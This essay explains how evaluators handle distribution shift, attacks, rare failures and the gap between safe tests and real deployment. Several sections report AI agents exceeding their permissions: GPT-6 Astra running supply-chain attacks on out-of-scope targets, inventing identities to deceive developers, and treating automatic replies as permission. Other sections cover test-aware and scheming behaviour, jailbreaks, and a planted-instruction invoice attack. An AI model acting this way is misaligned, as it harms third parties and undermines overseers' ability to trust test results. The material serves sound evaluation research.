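If δ = 1 for all patients, testing rises from 27% to 50% among the healthy and from 73% to 88% among the sick. Doctors still test sick patients more often. The evaluator can exclude the absurd case by limiting how far the two groups may move apart, while still allowing a larger change for everyone.

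Thams and colleagues tested their method on a classifier that identifies gender from computer-generated images of faces. The shifts changed how often features such as baldness or lipstick appeared in different groups. They described each shift with 31 numbers and limited its size, the square root of the sum of the numbers' squares, to 2.

Across 100 repetitions, the worst shifts the method found lowered average accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4%. In a typical repetition, the shift it found lowered accuracy more than any of 400 random shifts of the same size. Raising the limit to 8 increased the average drop from 3.8 to 23 percentage points. As with the radius of a ball, the evaluator can get a mild or an alarming result by changing the limit.

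The method is also fast because it approximates a shift's effect with a quadratic formula, but the approximation gets less reliable for larger shifts. At the limit of 2, it predicted an average accuracy of 86.3%, fairly close to the true 87.4%.

Both refinements require people to decide which parts of the world can change. This makes the worst case more realistic, but brings back much of the judgement that a purely mathematical definition of plausibility seemed to avoid. Thams and colleagues warn that the worst case may be "overly optimistic and misleading" if the evaluator leaves out important real changes.

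### Conditions that nobody has observed

The most serious problem with these methods is that they can only change how often known situations occur. If a situation has zero probability under known conditions and a positive probability in deployment, the relative entropy is infinite, so no ball of finite radius contains the deployment. The coding agent's test had no jobs longer than eight hours, but its deployment did, so the deployment was infinitely far from the test by this measure even though the difference was foreseeable.

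Breuer and Csiszár discuss this objection but don't consider it a serious practical obstacle. They suggest adding distributions that are close enough to those in the ball to have nearly the same expected loss. This is reasonable for a bond portfolio, where a slightly different interest rate produces a slightly different loss. It's much less convincing for an agent that gains the ability to send payments, because nobody knows whether its losses will stay close to what they were before.

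Subbaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that their method has the same limit. They say data from an emergency department can't reliably show how a model will perform in intensive care, where some events occur that never happen in an emergency department. The method of Thams and colleagues also has this limit, because its shifted distributions contain exactly the same situations as the original.

Other distances can compare distributions that contain different situations. The Wasserstein distance, for example, measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. To use it, the evaluator first has to define how far apart two situations are. For pictures, this might be a difference in pixels, but it's hard to think of a defensible number for the distance between reading a database and deleting it.

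### Distance and danger

A shift's distance is also a poor measure of its danger. In the hospital example, the change in ordering rate from 11% to 23% has a relative entropy of about 0.058. For a system with a known harm rate of 0.1%, a ball of that radius would allow a harm rate of 2.5%, which is 25 times as high. Yet Subbaswamy and colleagues found that doubling the ordering rate reduced accuracy only slightly. The shift was fairly large but mostly didn't affect what the model needed to make accurate predictions.

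The direction of a shift also matters, and a rule that treats all shifts of the same size alike would not account for it. In a simulation by Thams and colleagues, a small increase in testing slightly improved a model's predictions, a large increase made them worse, and a decrease did more damage than an equal increase.

Some dangerous shifts are tiny by this measure. If one job in 10,000 starts to involve a live database instead of a harmless copy, the overall mix of jobs hardly changes, but a single mistake could destroy customer records. The evaluator can assign such a mistake a higher loss, but only if the known conditions include live databases. The same shift can also affect one model far more than another, as with the disguised off-topic questions.

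A related problem, encountered in research on image classifiers, is that easily constructed shifts can be poor guides to real ones. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 models under 213 conditions. Some shifts were artificial, such as added noise or blur, and others were natural, such as a newly collected set of photographs. Models that performed better under the artificial shifts often had little or no advantage under the natural ones. Training on larger and more varied data helped most, but still left a considerable performance gap.

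Researchers later found more exceptions. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) found that improvements on artificial shifts can carry over to natural changes in texture and fine detail, but the same methods didn't help with other changes, such as where in the world a picture was taken.

More varied training data then helped a great deal. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. CLIP and an older model both had 76.2% accuracy on the usual test photographs, but on sketches of the same kinds of objects, CLIP scored 60.2% and the older model 25.2%. The internet has many drawings, so sketches were probably not very unusual for CLIP.

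The distance therefore depends on which conditions count as known. An evaluator can measure how far deployment is from the test, but the model's behaviour also depends on its training data, which outsiders usually can't see. These results come from image classifiers that are several years old, and they may not apply in detail to agents. They do suggest that an evaluator who adds typing errors or rewords prompts should check whether the test results predict how the model behaves under real changes in use before treating them as evidence about those changes.

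Choosing a distribution doesn't provide evidence about the future. A bank can calculate exactly how far an imagined recession is from its historical data, but to judge the recession's plausibility from that distance, it must assume that the data describe the economy it will face.

### Ways to choose the radius

Since the radius largely determines the result, an evaluator should be able to explain where it came from.

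Some statisticians choose a radius that covers sampling error. The known distribution is an estimate from limited data, so the true one could be slightly different, and the radius shrinks toward zero as the data grow. This doesn't allow for any real change in conditions. The radius would shrink in the same way even if the company planned to give the system to completely different users next month.

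A developer can set the radius better by measuring how much conditions changed between earlier months, customers or versions of a product, and then using the largest change or a high percentile. OpenAI's weekly figures for ChatGPT could be used this way, since they varied considerably even while the model stayed the same. If two similar hospitals differ by at least 0.058, a radius of 0.01 looks too small for a system that will move between hospitals.

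That figure is a minimum because it covers only one variable. Hospitals also differ in ways that nobody recorded, and adding variables never lowers the relative entropy. A developer who calibrates the radius on a few recorded variables should therefore limit the ball to shifts in those variables or use a larger radius. As with hard braking, there may also be too few past shifts to show how large a rare one could be.

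Figueres and colleagues score European stress test scenarios with a measure closely related to relative entropy. It runs from 0.5, for a scenario that requires no unusual shocks, to 1, for one that requires extremely unlikely shocks. The 2020 scenario scored 0.81, the 2023 scenario about 0.93 and the 2025 scenario about 0.90. They cite earlier research in which a scenario with a score of 0.83 was considered unlikely but not completely implausible, and they treat 0.8 as a sensible lower bound for a severe but plausible scenario. That bound helps identify scenarios that are too mild, but not ones that are too far-fetched.

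The ranking also depends on the starting point. By this score, the 2023 scenario was more extreme than the 2025 one. When Figueres and colleagues accounted for the financial stress at the start of each scenario, the 2025 scenario was slightly more severe, because it began in calmer conditions. An AI developer has the same problem if it measures distance from last year's average use when this month's use is already different.

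The radius can also be based on how quickly monitoring would detect a shift. Suppose a company checks 2,000 uses a month and would act once the evidence of a change reached odds of 20 to 1. On average, it would take about a month to notice a shift with a relative entropy of 3/2,000 = 0.0015. Within that radius, the harm rate could rise from 0.1% to about 0.32%, so the company might see six harmful uses in a month instead of the expected two. The calculation assumes that the company recognises harmful uses. It also doesn't cover larger shifts, which the company would notice sooner but perhaps only after serious damage.

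An evaluator who can't justify a single radius can report results for several. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue that when the evidence supports only a range of values, regulators should ask whether the proposed action is justified throughout that range. If past shifts suggest a radius between 0.01 and 0.1, the system with a known harm rate of 0.1% has a worst case between 0.82% and 3.75%. A company that can tolerate 5% doesn't need to narrow the range. A company with a limit of 1% needs better evidence about likely shifts, or a restriction that prevents the worst ones.

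For AI agents, these methods are most useful for conditions that developers already record and that change gradually, such as the mix of languages, the length of jobs or the share of new users. An evaluator can set a limit for each in ordinary units, such as long jobs making up at most 30% of the total, and then find the worst combination within those limits. A new tool or permission needs its own test.

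## How should evaluators treat attacks and rare disasters?

A declared domain, a replay of old conversations and an uncertainty set all depend partly on how often situations come up in ordinary use. That frequency is a poor guide to attacks, which the ISO 34502 highway standard leaves out. If a message that makes a chatbot misbehave turns up by chance once in a billion requests, an evaluator can reasonably ignore it as an accident, but someone who learns that it works can send it a thousand times a day.

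Frequency is also a poor guide to harm when one rare failure does more damage than all the common ones combined. Suppose a system makes a $20 mistake in one use out of 100 and a $5 million mistake in one out of a million. The common mistake costs $0.20 per use on average and the rare one $5, so the rare one accounts for 96% of the expected harm. A test of 10,000 uses has a 99% chance of missing the rare mistake.

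### Would a realistic attacker use it?

Researchers found in the 2010s that changes too small for people to see could make a classifier mislabel a picture. Dozens of papers then proposed defences, many of them citing security as a reason. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product where an attacker would need the change to be invisible, and couldn't find a convincing one.

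A common example in those papers was a stop sign that someone alters slightly so that a self-driving car misreads it. This takes machine learning expertise and may not work on the car's actual software. Knocking the sign over is easier and works in any light. The car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind blows them over.

Gilmer and colleagues ask what an attacker wants, what he knows about the system and how freely he can choose the input. In most of their examples he has a lot of freedom:

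- Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture to get past a copyright filter, because the viewers don't mind.
- A hidden command to a voice assistant only has to sound innocent to people in the room.
- A spammer can write anything that still delivers the advertisement.
- A thief with a stolen phone can show its face-recognition camera whatever he likes.

They argue that security research should study the changes a realistic attacker would use. For an AI system, an evaluator can judge how realistic an attack is by the access and skill it needs, its cost, what the attacker would gain and what alternatives the attacker has.

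Records of past attacks are useful when attackers settle on a method before the defender trains the system, because the defender can collect examples and train on them. But attackers who can study the finished system can adapt to it, so there is no fixed distribution to sample from.

Ian Goodfellow's co-authors on the paper argued that a classifier should be easier to attack if it makes mistakes in a larger part of the space of possible inputs. Goodfellow disagreed, arguing that the size of that part is mostly irrelevant. Errors can occupy a region of zero volume, where a random input would never land, and still be easy to exploit because an attacker can predict where they are.

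He would decide how much accuracy on ordinary inputs to give up for a defence by estimating how often attackers are present. If a defence adds 2 errors per 100 ordinary inputs and prevents 38 per 100 attacks, it reduces total errors once attacks exceed 2/(2 + 38) = 5% of inputs. The paper's break-even share for one real image classifier is 7.1%. Both calculations weight all errors equally. If a successful attack does ten times as much damage as an ordinary error, the 5% threshold falls to about 0.5%.

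### A rare input worth testing and a common one that isn't

Suppose a company uses an AI assistant to read suppliers' invoices from its email and prepare the payments. The assistant handles 100,000 invoices a year, and the evaluators are considering three inputs.

| | American date format | Text that tells the assistant to change a supplier's bank details | Invisible change to a scanned invoice |
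|---|---|---|---|
| Share of past invoices | 1 in 50 | None | None |
| Access needed | No attacker involved | An email address | A copy of the model's internal weights |
| Skill needed | None | Little | A lot |
| Cost per attempt | None | $1 | Thousands of dollars |
| Attacker's payoff | None | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Easier alternative | None | Deceiving staff by phone, which takes longer | The planted text |

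The assistant misreads the date on one in ten of the 2,000 American invoices each year. Each mistake costs about $5 in late fees, for a total of about $1,000 a year, and the suppliers will complain. The company can correct the mistakes as they come up and doesn't need a special safety test.

The evaluators should test the planted text even though it has never appeared, because an attacker makes money on average if more than one attempt in 40,000 succeeds. If attackers send 1,000 invoices containing it and one succeeds, the company loses $40,000. A few hundred harmless attempts can't rule out a success rate as low as one in 40,000, so the company should also have a person confirm every change of bank details.

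Evaluators can test the invisible change later, because an attacker with the skill to make it would normally plant text instead, which is easier. That could change once the company blocks the planted text or someone publishes a free program that makes the invisible change.

### What a test without safeguards can show

A released AI product usually consists of a model and separate safeguards, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has developers switch off their cyber classifiers for some of its tests to measure what the model itself can do. AISI acknowledges that the public doesn't get the models in this form.

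If a team tests only the complete product and sees no harm, it can't tell whether the model never tried anything harmful or the classifier stopped it. The difference matters if someone finds a way around the classifier. It also matters without an attacker, because OpenAI points out that the safeguards for a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra have to cover unauthorised actions by the model as well as malicious users.

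In July 2026, some agents in AISI's cyber tests used their internet access to target real people and organisations. AISI's technical paper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, reports 19 instances of unsanctioned action across 122 runs of two challenges. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

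Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, turned this kind of incident into a test at AISI. They gave a pre-release version of the model a hard cybersecurity exercise with a list of permitted targets, along with access to a simulated internet that seemed to be available by accident. Most runs began with a summary of many failed attempts, which let the team imitate a late stage of a long task without running all of it. Other language models simulated every tool and person, so the model's actions could not reach a real system.

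GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios, never did. In some runs, Astra invented identities to deceive the simulated developers of an open-source project.

These percentages don't estimate how often the released product will attack anyone. Souly and colleagues had a model write 100 scenarios and told it which kinds of situation were likely to provoke the behaviour. They expect OpenAI's classifiers would have blocked much of this behaviour. But some runs ended before the tested model could finish an attack, so longer runs might have produced a higher rate.

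The wording of the instructions made a large difference. In the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra to attack in early testing, it completed an attack in 26 of 50 runs. When the team added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", it did so in 4 of 49. A company that uses the model should probably include such a sentence, but an 8% failure rate is too high to rely on that sentence alone.

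In 82% of the runs in those ten scenarios, Astra asked permission for a specific action at least once. The only reply was an automatic message telling it to go on to the next step and use its best judgement. Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automatic. The older models never asked. An operator who leaves an agent running with a similar automatic reply could have the same problem without any attacker.

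The test's main weakness is that Astra might behave better when it is sure that a target is real. It often discussed whether its surroundings were real, and sometimes justified an attack by saying that they weren't. But the stated reason may not be the true one. In one case, Astra decided that a string was fake because it had 63 characters instead of 64, when it had 64. Astra also attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real.

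To estimate the rate of harm in the released product, an evaluator also needs to know how often the safeguards fail:

rate of harm = rate of attempts × share of attempts that the safeguards miss

If a model attempts an attack in 29.2% of certain situations and the safeguards miss 1% of the attempts, the rate of harm in those situations is about 0.3%. The evaluator has to measure the miss rate on the model's own attempts. A classifier that catches 99% of ordinary malicious requests may do much worse against a model that changes its approach to avoid detection, as OpenAI's long-running model did with a security scanner.

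### When the ranking depends on the test

OpenAI's replay of internal coding tasks gave the opposite ranking. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol in 54,218 tasks. Both results can be right, because most coding tasks don't involve a cybersecurity exercise in which every permitted approach has already failed.

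Astra's advantage in the ordinary tasks is about 0.07 percentage points, and its disadvantage in AISI's scenarios is about 23 points. If both tests counted the same kind of act, Astra would be the more harmful model if more than about one task in 320 resembled those scenarios. This calculation is rough, because a supply-chain attack could be far worse than a typical flagged act, and the classifiers would stop many of the attacks. But it shows why a company that does security work could sensibly prefer a different model from a company that builds websites.

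### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

AISI could observe attacks directly because it chose scenarios that provoked them. When a failure is much rarer, even a million replayed conversations may not contain one case. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to address this problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by learning more from the harmless answers.

A language model's answers vary, so a request that it refuses now might get a harmful answer if someone sends it again. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the request's elicitation probability, p. They measure it by sampling many answers to the same request, or by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful sentence. The forecast then takes three steps:

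1. Convert each request's p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
3. Extend the line to estimate the highest p in a much larger set of requests.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, these largest values follow one of three patterns, and the method assumes the Gumbel pattern. On that assumption, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. In this invented example, the factor is 0.7 and the last two rows are forecasts.

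| Number of requests | −ln p for the most dangerous request | Its chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 7 | 0.09% |
| 10,000 | 4.9 | 0.7% |
| 100,000 | 3.43 | 3.2% |

A developer who sent each of the 1,000 test requests once would almost certainly see nothing wrong. But among 100,000 requests, one probably gets a harmful answer about 3% of the time, and an attacker who found it and sent it 100 times would have a 96% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Risk can also build up without any especially dangerous request. If each of 100,000 requests has a one in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

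Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, mostly with older Claude models. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The lower rate is an advantage because a forecast that is too low makes a model seem safer than it is.

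However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. If 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have been off by an average of roughly 3,000-fold or more. The average absolute error was below two percentage points, so many of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities. Most of the tests also measured the chance of one exact sentence, but a model can give the same dangerous information in many ways. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method predicted whether the most dangerous request would work more than half the time, and it was right in 75% of cases.

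The forecasts extend to at most 1,000 times as many requests as the evaluators tested, while popular products handle billions. The test requests and the larger set came from the same source, and the simulated attackers didn't adapt to the model's answers. The method therefore shows the effect of more requests of the same kind, but not of a change in the kind of request.

Evaluators can also search automatically for inputs that cause a failure. Jones and colleagues warn that this can find failures too rare to matter and miss important ones by searching in the wrong place. Evaluators can partly address the first problem by asking whether a realistic attacker would run the same search.

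### Weighing probability against severity

In the example of the $20 and $5 million mistakes, suppose the one-in-a-million estimate comes from a forecast that could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. The expected cost of the rare mistake is then between $0.50 and $50 per use. Even the low end is more than the $0.20 for the common mistake, so the company should work on the rare mistake first and doesn't need a better forecast to decide that. But if the forecast was 3,000 times too high, the rare mistake costs less than a cent per use, and the company should work on the common mistake first.

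An average is also less useful when the company can't survive the loss. A company with $3 million in the bank goes bankrupt the first time it makes a $5 million mistake, even if the average cost per use is small. Averages are also less useful for deaths and other irreversible harm, so it makes sense to set an upper limit on the probability of such events as well as comparing expected losses.

If an evaluator multiplies a made-up probability by a large enough loss, any remote perturbation looks urgent. For example, a one-in-a-billion chance of a trillion-dollar loss has an expected cost of $1,000, even if the evaluator invented that probability. Evaluators should therefore identify a credible route to the disaster before weighing its severity. For an accident, the evidence might be a past near miss or a forecast from measured probabilities. For an attack, it might be a known method that someone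 could afford and would benefit from.

### If every system fails the worst case

The problem with a test that looks for the worst possible input is that every system fails it. The UK's AI Security Institute found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's December 2025 release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Image classifiers had the same problem. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defended classifier of handwritten digits, which nobody had beaten under the usual limits on small changes to an image. When they ignored those limits and changed only the background, it failed every time.

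If an evaluation counts any successful attack as a failure, its result can't help anyone choose between two systems or decide whether to release one. It also doesn't show whether a developer has made attacks harder. AISI's testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's rules, in one generation of models and several hours in a later one. Both generations fail a worst-case test, even though the later one took roughly 40 times as long to jailbreak.

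A more useful test limits the attacker's resources and sets the limit higher for more serious harm. A limit of several hours of expert work is probably high enough for testing whether an attacker can make a chatbot swear, but it is far too low for testing whether one can get help with a biological weapon. Gilmer and colleagues note that companies already use imperfect malware detectors on this basis, often where attackers have little financial reason to evade them.

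For theft, evaluators can base the limit on how much an attacker stands to gain. The invoice assistant is reasonably safe if an attacker has to spend more than $40,000 on average for each successful payment. This rule doesn't work for attackers who want to cause damage and don't care about money. For them, the evaluator has to estimate how much they could realistically spend, and most companies lack the intelligence about real groups needed to do that.

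Evaluators can make the limit explicit by reporting results for several budgets. AISI tested models on a simulated company network and plotted each model's progress against the number of tokens it had used. The models kept making progress as the budget grew. A model that fails with a small budget might succeed with a larger one, so reporting that an attack failed means little unless the evaluator also states the attacker's budget.

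The cost of an attack can also fall quickly. In December 2026, AISI reported on Zero Energy, a harder simulated network with no deliberately planted weakness. GPT-5.6 Sol never took it over, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost per success as $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The fastest run cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. An evaluator who had assumed that only a well-funded team could carry out such an attack would need to reconsider.

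Someone with $168 still couldn't necessarily break into a well-defended company, because AISI's test was easier than a real attack. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network, and some of the usual Windows protections were disabled. Mathur also reports, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, that a setup error let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended. A real attacker would have to get past the model's safeguards, find a way into the network and avoid the security staff. The running cost is now a small part of the difficulty, so evaluators should measure how hard those steps are.

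Evaluators can also overestimate protection if they measure it by how long testers need to find a jailbreak. If an expert spends ten hours on a universal jailbreak and 1,000 people copy it, that averages 36 seconds of work per person. For the most serious harms, evaluators should therefore assume that a working method will spread, and test how quickly the developer can detect and block it.

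## Can any test cover the step from a harmless test to real power?

GPT-6 Astra's attacks in AISI's supply-chain test couldn't hurt anyone, because the targets were simulated. The same attacks could hurt people when a company gives the model access to real systems for security work. Evaluators can test a model in a new language or on longer jobs before release, but they can't responsibly give a model they don't yet trust the power to do serious harm to see what it does.

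The safe-to-dangerous shift is the step from a test, where the system must be unable to do serious harm, to a deployment where it can. *Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift*, a 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, looks for a partial way around the problem this shift poses. The same group had argued in an earlier post that the problem is fundamental.

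### The argument step by step

1. A test of a model that nobody trusts yet has to limit the harm the model can do.
2. A useful deployment has to give the model some real power, and with it some ability to do harm.
3. However realistic the test is, this difference remains.
4. A capable enough model could notice the difference, at least in some situations.
5. If the model had aims that its developers would reject, it could behave well in tests and act on those aims only where it had real power.

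If all five hold, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about behaviour in deployment. A clean test result then can't rule out such aims, but that doesn't mean any existing model has them.

A model that suggests titles for holiday photographs needs hardly any real power, while an agent that manages a company's servers needs a lot. A test can also give a model limited real power, so that it can make small real mistakes, such as wasting $10, without risking a disaster. The last two steps are the most open to dispute, because they depend on what a particular model can do and what it is trying to achieve.

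A model could pass every safety test and still misbehave in deployment, even if it were bad at spotting tests. *Deployment Awareness Matters More Than Evaluation Awareness*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, compares two strategies. A model that misbehaves whenever it doesn't notice a test will do so in about ten of 1,000 tests even if it recognises 99% of them, and the evaluators will probably catch it. If it misbehaves only when it is sure that its actions have real effects, it can pass all 1,000 without recognising any of them as tests. It then needs only an occasional opportunity that is unmistakably real, perhaps in 1% of high-stakes deployments.

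Even a test that looked exactly like deployment could miss rare misbehavior. A model that misbehaved at random in one use out of 10,000 would have about a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 tests without misbehaving, and would then misbehave about 100 times in every million real uses. According to the post, though, a model would find this hard to do unnoticed, since it would probably have to reason about the plan where its developers could read it.

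### Why measuring awareness meets the same obstacle

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. If developers could show that a model had none, they would have a much better reason to expect its good behaviour to continue after release.

To measure how well a model can tell tests from deployment, evaluators need examples of both, and they can't collect real examples of a new model's deployment without deploying it. They could build a fake deployment and check whether the model can tell it from an ordinary test. But the fake deployment also has to be safe, so a model that called both of them tests would be right.

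An evaluator would need to already know that the real pair is harder to tell apart than the fake pair to conclude that a model that fails on the fake pair would also fail on the real one. The evaluator could also run increasingly realistic tests to find the point where the model stops recognising them. This is sensible with a cooperative model, but a model that hides its aims could also hide what it has noticed.

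The proponents of the argument also worry about what they call the problem of time. Even if the first hour of deployment looks exactly like the last test, the deployment continues for months, and its effects on the world build up. A patient model could wait for evidence that it has already been in use for a long time. Developers can't include the real consequences of a release in a test they run before it.

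### How recognisable are current tests?

OpenAI's work on deployment simulation, whose forecasts were only moderately accurate, also included a large experiment on whether a model can recognize tests. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 respond in real conversations, replayed conversations and six groups of conventional tests. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 then read each transcript and judged whether it came from a test or ordinary use.

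The researchers also searched the model's private reasoning for any statement that someone was evaluating its alignment, meaning whether it pursues the aims its developers intended. They searched for metagaming too, which is reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee its work.

| Source of the transcripts | Detector called it a test | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
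| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (hiding aims from developers) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (scoring well by unintended means) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| Four capability tests | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.84–29.06% |

The detector recognised nearly every conventional test, including private ones that the model is unlikely to have seen in training. It labelled replayed conversations as tests about as often as it did real ones, and many of its mistakes on real conversations involved users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The samples of about 300,000 real conversations and 224,000 replayed ones are too large for chance to explain the gap between the replayed conversations and the conventional tests.

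This is strong evidence that replaying real conversations makes a test more realistic, but much weaker evidence about a model that looks for real power, because most of these chats offered very little of it. The detector read finished transcripts and couldn't explore its surroundings. A model with something to gain could act and check whether the action had any effect, and a safe test has to block or fake the effects that matter most. For instance, OpenAI's simulator for coding agents gives read-only access to network services.

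The averages are also weak evidence about rare cases. A model that waits for an unmistakable opportunity can treat every ordinary chat as a possible test, whether the detector flags 5% of those chats or none.

Researchers can also make conventional tests more realistic. Anthropic rewrote the scenarios in its Petri tool and added a classifier that screens for realism. Both changes reduced evaluation awareness in an experiment with ten models. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* had trained probes on the internal activations of Llama-3.3-70B to separate tests from deployment. The probes classified existing deception tests as test-like, so those tests had plenty of room for improvement.

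The problem may get worse as models grow. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues measured this internal distinction in 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and found that it followed a power law in model size. But these models are small by current standards, and a model can represent a distinction without acting on it.

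### Does awareness change behaviour?

OpenAI says that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some behavioural alignment tests, and cites work on its own o3 and on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that alter a model's awareness of being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes one such experiment from a study of training against scheming. When the researchers edited a model's reasoning to remove its recognition of a test, its covert behaviour increased. Unless the editing disturbed the model in some other way, its good behaviour had depended partly on thinking it was being tested.

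The same researchers filtered this kind of reasoning out of the early training examples, but it still increased during a short training run. The speaker expects the same at any company that trains modern models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results.

The kind of test the model thinks it is taking also matters. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separated thoughts such as "the user is testing my ability to follow instructions" from thoughts about a test of the model's boundaries. In Qwen3-32B, compliance with requests was 24 to 46 percentage points higher with the thoughts about ability. Suppressing all awareness at once could therefore raise or lower the measured harm rate, depending on which thoughts were more common.

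Searching a model's reasoning for mentions of a test can miss some of the effect that test-related cues have on its behavior. *Eval-related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts* reports that, in about 32,000 runs with six models, how the prompt presented the situation predicted changes in refusals more reliably than anything the models wrote about being tested. An individual researcher published these results to invite criticism, so they need independent confirmation.

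These experiments show that models respond to the appearance of a test. None of them shows a model holding back in tests while waiting for real power, which is the concern behind the argument. A model could refuse more often in tests because its training rewarded refusals in similar situations.

### Comparing the model with people

It is unsafe to let an untrusted model explore a real deployment to see whether it can tell that the deployment is real. *Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift* proposes that people explore in the model's place.

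A trusted team of experts works in two kinds of environment. One closely resembles the model's tests, and the other gives the experts real tools with real effects. The team tries to tell which is which. If it can't, a model no more capable than the experts probably can't either.

Language models are better than people at some parts of this task, especially drawing conclusions from small details in a text. The proposal deals with this by training the model as a classifier on the team's transcripts, with the correct answers supplied. The method is safe because the model takes no actions during this training, and the researchers think an expert-level model is unlikely to be able to resist it. People then explore, and the model helps interpret what they find.

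The argument for this approach is that it is cautious. People notice some differences that the model couldn't, so they will often be better than the model at recognizing a test, and a test that fools them meets a higher standard than necessary. Developers could also use the results to make their tests more realistic without ever giving the untrusted model real power.

The main gap is exploration, because a model might use details that people overlook to decide where to look next, and a classifier trained on human transcripts wouldn't reveal this. The researchers say they have no strong evidence either way. They also don't expect the method to work for AI far beyond human ability, and they say the method alone can't rule out scheming.

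A reader's comment under the post points out that a sample can easily miss rare cases, which also limits deployment simulation. The model might need only one deployment in a billion that is too complex for anyone to have faked. The team could search for such cases, but it would have to guess what they look like.

### Giving power in steps

Developers can also increase an agent's power in stages. Suppose a company lets an agent make payments of up to $100 and raises the limit to $10,000 only after 1,000 payments without a problem. The agent has real power from the start, but the company can't lose more than $100,000 in the first stage.

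If the agent misuses one payment in 500 whatever the amount, the first stage has an 86% chance of revealing it:

1 − (1 − 1/500)^1,000 ≈ 86%

Staged release works well against carelessness and against a model that takes any opportunity to misbehave. It also produces evidence that no simulation can, since the payments are real. But if the agent would steal only amounts above $5,000, the first stage won't reveal it. Each increase in the limit is a smaller safe-to-dangerous shift, and a model can behave well until the limit is high enough. The company can still cap the loss at each stage and watch more closely just after each increase.

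Developers can similarly let an older model that they have already released explore a deployment, and check whether it can tell the deployment from a test. This adds little risk because they have already accepted the risk of that model. It also takes few resources, but it shows only what a weaker model can recognise, and released models probably don't try very hard to spot the difference.

### Looking inside the model

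A model that behaves well only in tests must differ internally between tests and deployment, and researchers may be able to find or change that difference. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* tried this on a model trained to behave differently in tests.

The behaviour was harmless. The model added type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often in tests than in deployment. When the researchers adjusted its internal activations during a test, it wrote code as it would in deployment. They had worked out the adjustment from the original model, before the extra training, and the most encouraging part of the result is that it still worked after that training. A developer could perhaps do the same with a saved early version of a model that might since have learned to hide something.

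If this worked reliably, it would answer much of the argument, because evaluators could see deployment behaviour without giving the model any power. But the researchers already knew the deployment behaviour, so they could check that they had restored it. To check this with a new model that might be scheming, evaluators would again have to deploy it for real. A habit of adding labels to code may also be much easier to switch off than a plan.

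*Deployment Awareness Matters More Than Evaluation Awareness* adds two reasons for caution. If developers train a model whenever they detect strategic reasoning, it may learn to behave the same way without detectable reasoning. The internal evidence may also be ambiguous, which would make it easy for a company under pressure to explain it away.

### When tests reached real systems

All these methods try to bring tests closer to deployment. In 2026, several tests came closer than anyone intended.

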